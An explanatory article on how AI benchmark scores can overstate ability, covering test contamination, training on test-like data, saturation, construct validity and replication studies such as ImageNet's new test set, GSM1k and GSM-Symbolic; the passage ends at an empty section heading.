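# Why AI Benchmark Scores Can Mislead About Intelligence

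## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it is the usual way to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and governments treat those scores as a measure of how capable it is. Many people also rely on a vibe check, an informal judgement of how clever a model is, based on trying it out. Both methods are informative, but both can show improvement when the ability being judged has not changed. How that happens depends on how developers build and test a language model.

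### Training and testing

A language model is a program that produces text. It gains its abilities from examples rather than hand-written rules, in stages that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In pre-training, the developer feeds a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet, through a neural network (layers of simple connected units), which predicts each next piece of a passage from what came before. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly changes the strengths of the connections. After weeks or months, the result is a base model with a broad store of information. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use by training it on chosen examples and rewarding answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can check. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied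 with the results. The training text may therefore contain the tests, and developers use test results to help guide the training.

GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, is a simple example of a benchmark. A problem of this kind might be to work out how many rolls a baker made if she filled seven bags with twelve rolls each and had five left over. Testing software sends each problem to the model and compares the model's final number with a stored answer (here 89). The score is the share of answers that match. The software around the model during the test, called the harness, may also give it tools, memory or repeated attempts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the phenomenon GSM8K is meant to measure (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (answering word problems) and the metric (exact match with the right answer).

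Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace benchmarking to the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had funded many projects that made ambitious promises about translation and machine vision, and its staff needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. The agency began to set concrete problems with public training data and to score competing programs on a held-out test, whose items the programs had not trained on. The method has a good record. For example, the protein-structure models that won John Jumper and Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize in 2024 had far outperformed earlier methods on such a benchmark.

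### From the items to everything like them

Suppose a model solves 60% of 1,000 word problems. Those 1,000 problems are of no interest in themselves. A reader concludes that the model would solve about 60% of similar problems, hence that it can reason mathematically up to a point, and perhaps that it is more intelligent than a model with 50%. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the inference as

M(F) ∧ A → I

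where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions that someone adds to them, and I for the conclusion. Without A, the scores support claims about performance on the test and nothing beyond it.

Concluding from a benchmark score that a model will do about as well on similar problems requires three assumptions. First, the items must be a random sample of those problems, which they often are not. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A score on AIME therefore poorly predicts performance on problems with large, awkward numbers. Second, there must be enough items. The usual estimate of the random error in a score s on n items is √(s(1 − s)/n), which for a score of 60% is about 4.9 percentage points on 100 items and about 1.5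 points on 1,000. Third, the items must be independent of the model, which mainly means that its developer did not train it on them. This assumption is the hardest to check for models that learn from much of the public internet.

### Contamination and its degrees

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) compare it to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by working through the questions and the other by using the answer key. The score doesn't show which method a student used, and outsiders usually cannot inspect an AI model's training data to check for test items.

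In the most obvious case, someone posts a test's questions and answers on a web page, and an exact copy ends up in the training data. Developers look for such copies by searching for strings that appear in both the test and the training data. For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words shared with a test item.

A search for matching strings can miss paraphrases and translations of test items. Training on items that match the test in meaning but not in wording is called soft contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training item as a match if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For instance, one programming benchmark includes the exercise of turning a list that contains other lists into a single flat list. They found a function that does exactly this in an open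 model's training data, written with different code and names. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which rephrased test items evaded the string filters, and training on them raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4, a far stronger model.

Training data can resemble a test without containing any of its items. For example, a developer might add a hundred thousand multiple-choice questions because the popular tests are multiple-choice. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task and insist that it "is not a malpractice". That is hard to dispute, since anyone learns a task by practicing it. But when a model with a lot of this practice is compared with one that has had little, the gap between their scores partly measures the practice. Angulo and colleagues are stricter, and count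 it as contamination when a pattern is so common in training that the model can bypass the intended reasoning. The symptom they point to is a model that solves a new word problem but fails when someone changes the names or numbers.

According to Angulo and colleagues, a private test set keeps copies and paraphrases of its items out of the training data but blocks none of the other ways a model can get the answers. If a medical test draws on published case reports, those reports are probably already in the training data. A question about which gene causes a disease tests only recall if the model's training data extend past the date of the discovery. A model with access to tools may also find the answers during the test.

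### What a leak does to a score

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, treat a benchmark score as a mixture of exam technique and real generalisation, and define the inflation as the observed score minus the score on questions free of contamination. A little arithmetic gives a feel for the sizes. Let f be the leaked share of the items, m the model's accuracy on the leaked items and g its accuracy on items it has not trained on. Then

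observed score = f × m + (1 − f) × g

Suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 items have leaked (f = 0.1). If the model gets every leaked item right (m = 1) and 60% of the others (g = 0.6), it gets 100 correct answers from the leaked items and 540 from the remaining 900. It scores 64%, but would have scored 60% if no items had leaked.

Four points can change how models rank. A rival that trained on none of the items and solves 62% of such problems is the better model, but it would score two points lower on the leaderboard. Chance can also produce a gap this large. On 1,000 items, two equally good models whose mistakes are independent can easily differ by four points. A larger test reduces this random error, but it doesn't reduce the error from leaks if the same share of items has leaked. With 10,000 items, the same allowance for chance falls below one and a half points, while a leak of one item in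 ten still adds four.

Leaked test items inflate a score by f × (m − g), where f is the share of items leaked, m is the model's accuracy on those items, and g is its accuracy on fresh ones. If a tenth of the items leak and the model recalls them perfectly, a model that solves 90% of fresh problems gains one point, while a model that solves 30% gains seven. Leaks therefore tend to raise weak models' scores most and narrow the gaps between models. If the model retains nothing from the leaked items, m equals g and the score does not change, so finding test items in a training set does not by itself show that a score is wrong.

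In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and found 13.8% of them online with the correct answer. This makes it plausible that a tenth of a test's questions were in a model's training data, but doesn't confirm it. A question can be online without having entered a given model's training data, and the search would have missed most paraphrases.

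The formula is also weak because it assumes that the leak does not affect g. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded items from half of a reasoning benchmark and found that accuracy rose on the other half too, by 10 to 11 points when the reworded items were about as rare as in real training data. Related benchmarks mostly showed no such gain. If leaked items raised accuracy on the remaining 900 problems from 60% to 65%, the observed score would be 68.5%, and deleting the leaked items would lower it only to 65%. Most developers do not track or disclose contamination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so outsiders rarely know f or m and cannot calculate g.

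### When the top scores bunch together

Small distortions matter most when models' scores are close, and on many benchmarks they are now very close. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too near the ceiling to be told apart. For example, five models might all score between 97% and 98% on a 200-item test, a spread of two questions.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the gap's estimated random error. The result, R, is used to compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the error. The paper classed 29 of 60 benchmarks as saturated, but that count depends on how the error is estimated. To keep very large tests from dominating, the estimate uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, which makes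 the error larger and saturation easier to find. Using the full number hardly changed the order of the benchmarks, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same category.

If a benchmark is valid, top marks across the board can mean that the task is solved, as Akhtar and colleagues note, so saturation is not in itself a sign of cheating. They also found that public benchmarks saturated no faster than those with private test sets. This is consistent with real progress, though they had only four private benchmarks to compare.

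### From word problems to reasoning

A model's score on a clean, large and representative set of word problems shows how well it solves word problems. Calling that ability mathematical reasoning is a further claim, and it depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a capability, like a personality trait, is a construct, which means it can't be measured directly the way height can.

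A model can fail GSM8K's baker problem by misreading it or making a multiplication error, even if its reasoning is otherwise sound. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks, judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics but are more cautious about treating the result as evidence of "logical reasoning". That distinction seems right, because validity depends on the claim being made about a score. The same 95% can be good evidence for a narrow claim but poor evidence for a broad one.

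Competition widens the gap between a benchmark score and the ability it is meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) gives Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about economic policy, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, whose developers chose their mixture of pre-training data by comparing how alternatives affected benchmark results. This can favour what the benchmark tests over everything it leaves out, even if no test items leak into the training data. But Goodhart's law doesn't predict how far a score and an ability will diverge. A data mixture that raises mathematics scores may well do so by making the model better at mathematics, and only evidence from outside the benchmark can settle whether it did.

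### Two meanings of intelligence

The last step, inferring intelligence from an ability, is difficult because people disagree about what "intelligence" means. In one sense, it is skill at many tasks. A model that can draft a contract, find a bug and solve an equation is intelligent in proportion to how much it can do and how well, however it acquired those skills. Average scores on broad tests such as MMLU suit this meaning.

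In the other sense, intelligence is efficiency at learning new tasks, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. The AI researcher François Chollet has turned this idea into a formal definition. Two models with equal scores are not equally intelligent in this sense if one needed a million practice problems and the other needed ten, so a score without the model's training history is weak evidence of its intelligence.

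A fair amount of the argument about AI comes from this difference. Training on the test task is acceptable under the first meaning if the skill carries over to real work, but it spoils the measurement under the second, because the test was supposed to be new. People who agree on every score can therefore still disagree about whether a model is intelligent. Contamination, where a model has trained on the test's own questions, is one of the few faults that both sides count against a score.

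Researchers have found scores going wrong at each of these steps. Some have written new versions of old tests to see whether the scores held up, or searched a model's training data for the answers. Others have found grading errors, people voting for answers because of their style, and the same model earning different scores depending on how the testers ran it. Researchers have also tried to measure ability better, using puzzles that reward learning something new, tasks rated by how long they take a person, and unsolved mathematical problems, which had no answer key to leak.

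## Old tests written afresh, from ImageNet to grade-school mathematics

The simplest check for an inflated score is to write a new test using the same method as the old one and give both to the same models. If a score depends on something particular to the old items, it should fall on the new ones. But it will also fall if the new items are harder, and much of the dispute over these experiments has been about which explanation accounts for the drop.

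### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and a model that takes the test has to choose the right label for each photograph out of 1,000. In 2012 AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network, beat its rivals by such a wide margin that it set off what Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls a "deep learning revolution". Researchers then competed for years on the same test images. They didn't train on those images, but they often chose between versions of a model by checking which scored best on them. Someone who tries a hundred versions and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck with those photographs.

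Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate photographs from about the same years on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the originals. Then they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the images that showed a given object from grids of 48. This gave them 10,000 new test images.

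Every model did worse on the new images, by roughly 10 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues put the loss at about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. The best model slipped to third and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. A straight line predicts the new scores well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

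Each point that a model had gained on the old test was therefore worth slightly more than a point on the new one.

To sort out the possible causes, let S be a model's score on the old test and S′ its score on the new one. Let D be the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of images like the old ones, and D′ the same for images like the new ones. Then

S − S′ = (S − D) + (D − D′) + (D′ − S′)

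S − D is the inflation from years of tuning on the old images, D − D′ is the difference in difficulty, and D′ − S′ is chance, about one point either way with 10,000 images. If tuning were the main cause of the drop, the newest models' scores should have dropped the most, because those models had inherited the most tuning, but they dropped slightly less than the older models' scores. Recht and colleagues leave open the possibility that tuning might have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

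Harder images can produce this pattern without any tuning. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Raising μ lowers every model's accuracy without changing their ranking. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but a rise in difficulty that lowers the best model's accuracy from 82.9% to 72.2% would lower AlexNet's from 56.5% to about 42%, close to the 44% it scored.

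They also showed how easily a test's difficulty can shift. They drew three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying how often the workers had picked the images. On the set whose images an average of 93% of workers had picked, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. At 85% the models scored 3.2 points lower, and at 73%, the set used in the main comparison, they scored 11.8 points lower. That 14-point range is wider than the gap between the best and worst neural networks after AlexNet.

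This doesn't fully explain the fall, because the workers had picked the original images only 71% of the time. By that measure, the main new set should have been no harder than the old one. Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how people chose the images, but they can't say what makes the new ones harder. The new images may be harder only for machines. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image test that the team also rebuilt, people's accuracy didn't change significantly, even on the images that were hardest for the models. So the old scores overstated how well the models recognised objects, though probably not because anyone had tuned the models to the test.

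### A thousand new word problems

Memorisation is a likelier suspect with language models. OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021, and its 1,319 test problems have been public ever since. For Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, the data company Scale AI paid people about $180,000 to write and check a replacement, GSM1k, with 1,205 problems. One of them asks what price Lee must get per share to make $24 on six shares that cost $40 each. (The answer is $44.)

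Much of the work on GSM1k went into matching GSM8K's difficulty. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples, aimed for a set number of solution steps and were not allowed to use AI. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The team also removed problems until the remaining answers were about as large as GSM8K's. When 19 people tried to spot the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People working against the clock solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so GSM1k is probably no harder.

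| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |

The largest fall was eight points. Almost every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored about the same on both tests. The exact gaps are less certain than they appear in the table. When Zhang and colleagues put different worked examples before the questions, the fall for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, although the general pattern by family stayed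 similar.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs that the models had met GSM8K in training. A language model gives a probability to each next piece of a text, so one can measure how readily it would reproduce a test problem word for word. They used the average

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where the xᵢ are the pieces of the problem and c is its length in characters. Models that reproduced GSM8K more readily tended to fall further on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives this number as r², but the analysis presents it as the correlation itself.) That is a modest link, and some models don't fit it at all. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest falls but was not especially likely to reproduce the test. The Llemma models were likely to reproduce it, and their public training data did contain a few GSM8K problems, yet they barely fell. Contamination is therefore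 only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

The steady scores of the strongest models don't prove that their training data were clean, because a leak adds little to a score that is already high. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that these models had learned to solve such problems than that their developers had been more careful with the data. They pointed to Mistral Large, the only Mistral model whose score showed no sign of a drop, since it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only one of its models.

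Even the models whose scores fell most had learned some general problem-solving skill. Phi-2 lost about six points but still solved just over half of the new problems. Its score was close to that of Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times as large.

### Changed numbers and small kiwis

GSM1k's problems were entirely new. Smaller changes to existing problems can show more exactly what causes a model's errors. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times, keeping the solution steps the same. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o's score barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores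 more than changing the names.

Another version adds a remark that doesn't affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? He picks 2 × 44 = 88 on Sunday, and the smaller ones still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

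Remarks like this lowered every model's score. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. It had still scored 94.0% when each problem had two extra conditions that did affect the answer, while Gemma 2 9B dropped to 41.8%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models' behavior is "more akin to sophisticated pattern matching" than to logical reasoning. On this reading, a model repeats steps that went with similar wording in its training data. In school problems, a phrase like "five of them were" often leads to a subtraction, so the model subtracts. The best support came from a further test, in which they showed models eight solved versions of the same problem before asking the one with the useless remark. Several models still did no better with the right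 steps in front of them, though some weaker models improved a lot.

### Do the falls show a lack of reasoning?

The drop in scores when names and numbers are changed is weaker evidence than it looks. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that each original score rests on only 100 questions. For a score of 88%, the 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 93%, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop to 82.1% on the variants could be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a statistical test that treats the original score as exact. In a later version of their paper, they accept that the differences are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

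Those assumptions are rather strict, because they don't account for the variants coming from the same 100 questions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models with a method that allows each template its own difficulty, and found a significant change in eight. They argue that this weakens the original claim, and it does rule out saying that all models fall. But we would expect only about one such result in 20 models by chance, so several of the changes were real. For the other twelve models, the test may have been too small to detect a modest fall.

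Larger numbers in the new problems explain part of the fall in scores. In the template Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example, the original problem has 62 toys, while the variants have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two of the models get additions wrong as the numbers grow. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points; its observed fall over all the templates was 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated fall was under one point. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole set, and once they allowed for this, four of the eight statistically significant falls were no longer significant. Phi-2's fall also stopped being significant when they had it write a short program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and one other model,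 the only explanation they could find was that the model was repeating patterns from its training data.

Whether an arithmetic slip counts against reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into two steps, turning the text into operations and carrying them out, and count only the first step as reasoning. This seems fair to someone who sets up the right sum but forgets to carry a one. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a child who understood the mathematics would not do worse if only the names in a problem changed. That may be true, but they don't report children's scores on the same problems.

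The kiwi mistake is different because the arithmetic, 88 − 5 = 83, is correct. The mistake was choosing to subtract. The main objection here is that the remarks were ambiguous. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a reader may reasonably wonder why five small kiwis are mentioned. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun from March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its problems with useless remarks, so Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 problems. Accuracy on these fell about as far as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the remarks truly irrelevant. One of those mentioned a 15% discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem about fewer than 50. On the 117 problems, the three models lost at most two points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

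This is good evidence that 2026 models can ignore a remark that is clearly beside the point. It is a less convincing defence of the 2024 models, because a language model did the sorting and may have thrown out exactly the remarks that mislead language models, whether or not a careful person would find them ambiguous. When Opus 4.6 did the sorting, it kept 36% of the remarks rather than 12%, and the models again showed no clear fall, but the same worry applies. Ambiguity also doesn't explain some of the original mistakes. One problem gives today's prices for school supplies, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

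A model can make mistakes like that and still be able to reason. o1-preview got about three in four of the problems with irrelevant remarks right, which would be surprising if it couldn't work out what a question was asking. People who can reason well also misread questions when they hurry. The 2024 results fit careless reasoning at least as well as an inability to reason, though carelessness alone was a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on those models.

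### Rankings and scores

Recht and colleagues' models lost more than ten points but kept their order. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks this is typical. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), Hardt argues that accuracies rarely carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that rankings often do. One example is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers made the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as before. In this view, a score of 72% or 83% means little by itself, but a benchmark can establish which model is better. That would help to explain how benchmarks could be "the mistake that made machine learning", as Hardt described them to Quanta Magazine.

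The argument is strongest when every model has learned from the same data, as in the ImageNot experiment. Developers of language models each choose their own data, often with the benchmarks in mind, which complicates direct comparisons, according to Agenda Bookshop's summary of the book. GSM1k shows how a ranking can then fail. Math-Shepherd scored a point higher than Llama 3 70B on GSM8K but five points lower on the new problems, and the order reversed in the same way when Zhang and colleagues changed the worked examples.

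## Training on test-like data, and what an open corpus revealed

A model whose score drops on fresh questions, as several did on GSM1k, may have memorised the old test or may have trained on a lot of similar material. Examining its training data could show which, but outsiders rarely have access to that data, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its developers published the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched that data for reworded test items, known as soft contamination.

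### Searching by meaning

Rewriting "How many apples does Tom have left?" as "Find the number of apples that remain" keeps the problem the same but leaves no long run of shared words for a string filter to find. Computer programs are even easier to disguise, because renaming the variables is often enough.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested several published filters on pairs they had already identified as duplicates. The best filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, searches for 50 matching characters. It caught 6.5% of the pairs for CodeForces (competitive programming problems) and 0.3% for MBPP (short Python exercises). Together, the filters caught 10.9% and 0.6%. These rates are low partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, so most of the remaining duplicates were the kind that filters miss.

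To find duplicates by meaning, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If **a** and **b** are the lists for two texts, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

which is close to 1 when the lists point in the same direction. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each programming problem, they took 100 of the most similar texts from each dataset and had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether learning to solve the one would be enough to solve the other. They needed this step because two texts can share a topic without posing the same problem.

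Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, and so did 76% of the CodeForces problems. At least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the post-training data, an error that Olmo 3's developers have since fixed. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the programming figures lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pre-training data and their judge missed some hand-labelled duplicates. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. With 100 candidates per problem, an error rate of 1.4% would give three-quarters of the problems at least one false match. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs to reduce such errors, but a safer figure for CodeForces is 28%, the share of problems whose single closest match was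 a duplicate. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of its closest matches were duplicates, far more than these errors could produce.

### What the duplicates taught

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. They split each benchmark in half and trained the model on copies or altered versions of one half, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. Then they tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

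| Benchmark | Training items | Score before | Half trained on | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR | Altered versions | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
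| MBPP | Altered versions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

The model did as well on MuSR stories it had never trained on as on those it had, so it had done more than memorize answers. Training on the same topic was not enough to produce this gain. When the researchers trained the model on the most similar texts that were not duplicates, its MuSR and MBPP scores barely changed, and its ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9%.

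Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation when it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. For example, a model might learn how clues are hidden in one benchmark's stories without getting better at solving mysteries written differently.

The evidence that the generalisation is "shallow" is weaker than the evidence that it happens. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective, the benchmark paired with MuSR, and guessing on True Detective gives about 24%. A modest improvement may not show up on a test that hard. ZebraLogic was paired with ARC-Challenge, whose school science questions have little to do with logic puzzles. The most closely matched pair was MBPP and HumanEval, both sets of short Python problems, and training on altered versions of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points.

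The researchers found the 10- to 11-point gain at a "realistic" rate of contamination, but that rate probably isn't realistic for obscure or difficult exercises, though it may be for simple, popular ones. They estimated from MBPP that about four in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, then applied that rate to MuSR, for which they had found no duplicates. Because they duplicated 125 MuSR items at once, the duplicates made up 5% of the training set.

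One can also object that learning a kind of task is simply learning. Someone who needs short Python functions has no reason to care how a model learned to write them. Spiesberger and colleagues accept much of this, noting that developers may aim to include every common task in the training data and that models may be useful even if most of their generalisation is shallow. But they argue that developers should then say so, because people usually take a test score as evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar problems. This seems right, because an MBPP score is poor evidence of how Olmo 3 would handle a kind of programming missing from its training data.

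### Giving every model the same practice

Some training towards tests is deliberate. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by similarity to benchmark examples and favours the closest for pre-training. The top-ranked documents have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the examples, so the method mostly supplies related material rather than the test itself. This is training on the test task, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues worked out how to compare models that have done different amounts of it.

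They took 56 base models and described each one's accuracy A by

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computation used in pre-training, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above the guessing rate r, and α is how fast it then rises. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, which makes θ the newer models' advantage at equal computation. They chose that date because developers' reports from about then began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pre-training. The advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

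Then they trained every model further on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before MMLU, and 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, which left the newer models with a small advantage that was not statistically significant. By their measure, models' progress since November 2023 in scoring higher with the same computation was a sixth of what it had seemed. The average model moved almost eight places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21.

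Another experiment makes it unlikely that leaked questions caused the newer models' lead on MMLU. Two other question sets, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no advantage under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models scored much higher than the older ones. On MMLU itself, the newer models' lead disappeared without the lettered options. Much of that lead therefore came from being better at multiple-choice questions rather than from greater knowledge.

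Unfamiliarity with the format can also mask a model's ability. On MMLU, the older models scored no better than guessing unless their pre-training used at least about 10²² arithmetic operations. Above that point, scores rose quickly, a jump researchers call emergence. After the models trained on 64,000 practice examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so some smaller models that had scored no better than guessing did better after a little practice.

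A more generous reading of the GSM8K result is that working through 600,000 problems teaches mathematics as well as the style of the test. The older models caught up after extra practice, which shows that they could learn what the newer ones had learned, but doesn't make the newer models' skill less real. The score before the extra practice matters to someone who plans to use a model as it is, while the score afterwards matters more to someone who plans to train it further.

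Equal practice is also expensive, and suitable material may not exist. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a cheaper version that needs no separate training set. It uses one example from the benchmark, then lets the model practise on the remaining questions. This brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, closer together.

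### A hundred copies of a test

Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 duplicates only after it had finished pre-training. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) included the test from the start. They trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths), on web text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum.

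When the researchers then reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to between zero and 0.04%. These models had memorised solutions without learning any usable mathematics. On MuSR, by contrast, exact copies had helped Olmo 3 with unseen stories, probably because it could already solve two-thirds of them and the worked answers built on that ability.

Adding randomness also exposed the memorisation. A language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely option. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, scores fell by up to a factor of 40 for heavily contaminated models but only by about half for lightly contaminated ones. One wrong piece can make the rest of a recited solution go wrong, and this is more likely to happen in a long solution.

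The threshold of 100 copies won't apply to large models. A hundred copies of MATH contain about 140 million tokens (the pieces a model divides text into), or 2% of what the largest model in the study trained on. For a model that trains on 30 trillion tokens, as some of Meta's Llama 4 models did, the same hundred copies would be about 0.0005%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the copies, although larger models gained more from a given number of copies. Even a single copy made the models better at predicting the text of the solutions, though it took many more to help them get any answers right.

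### Qwen2.5 and the missing halves of questions

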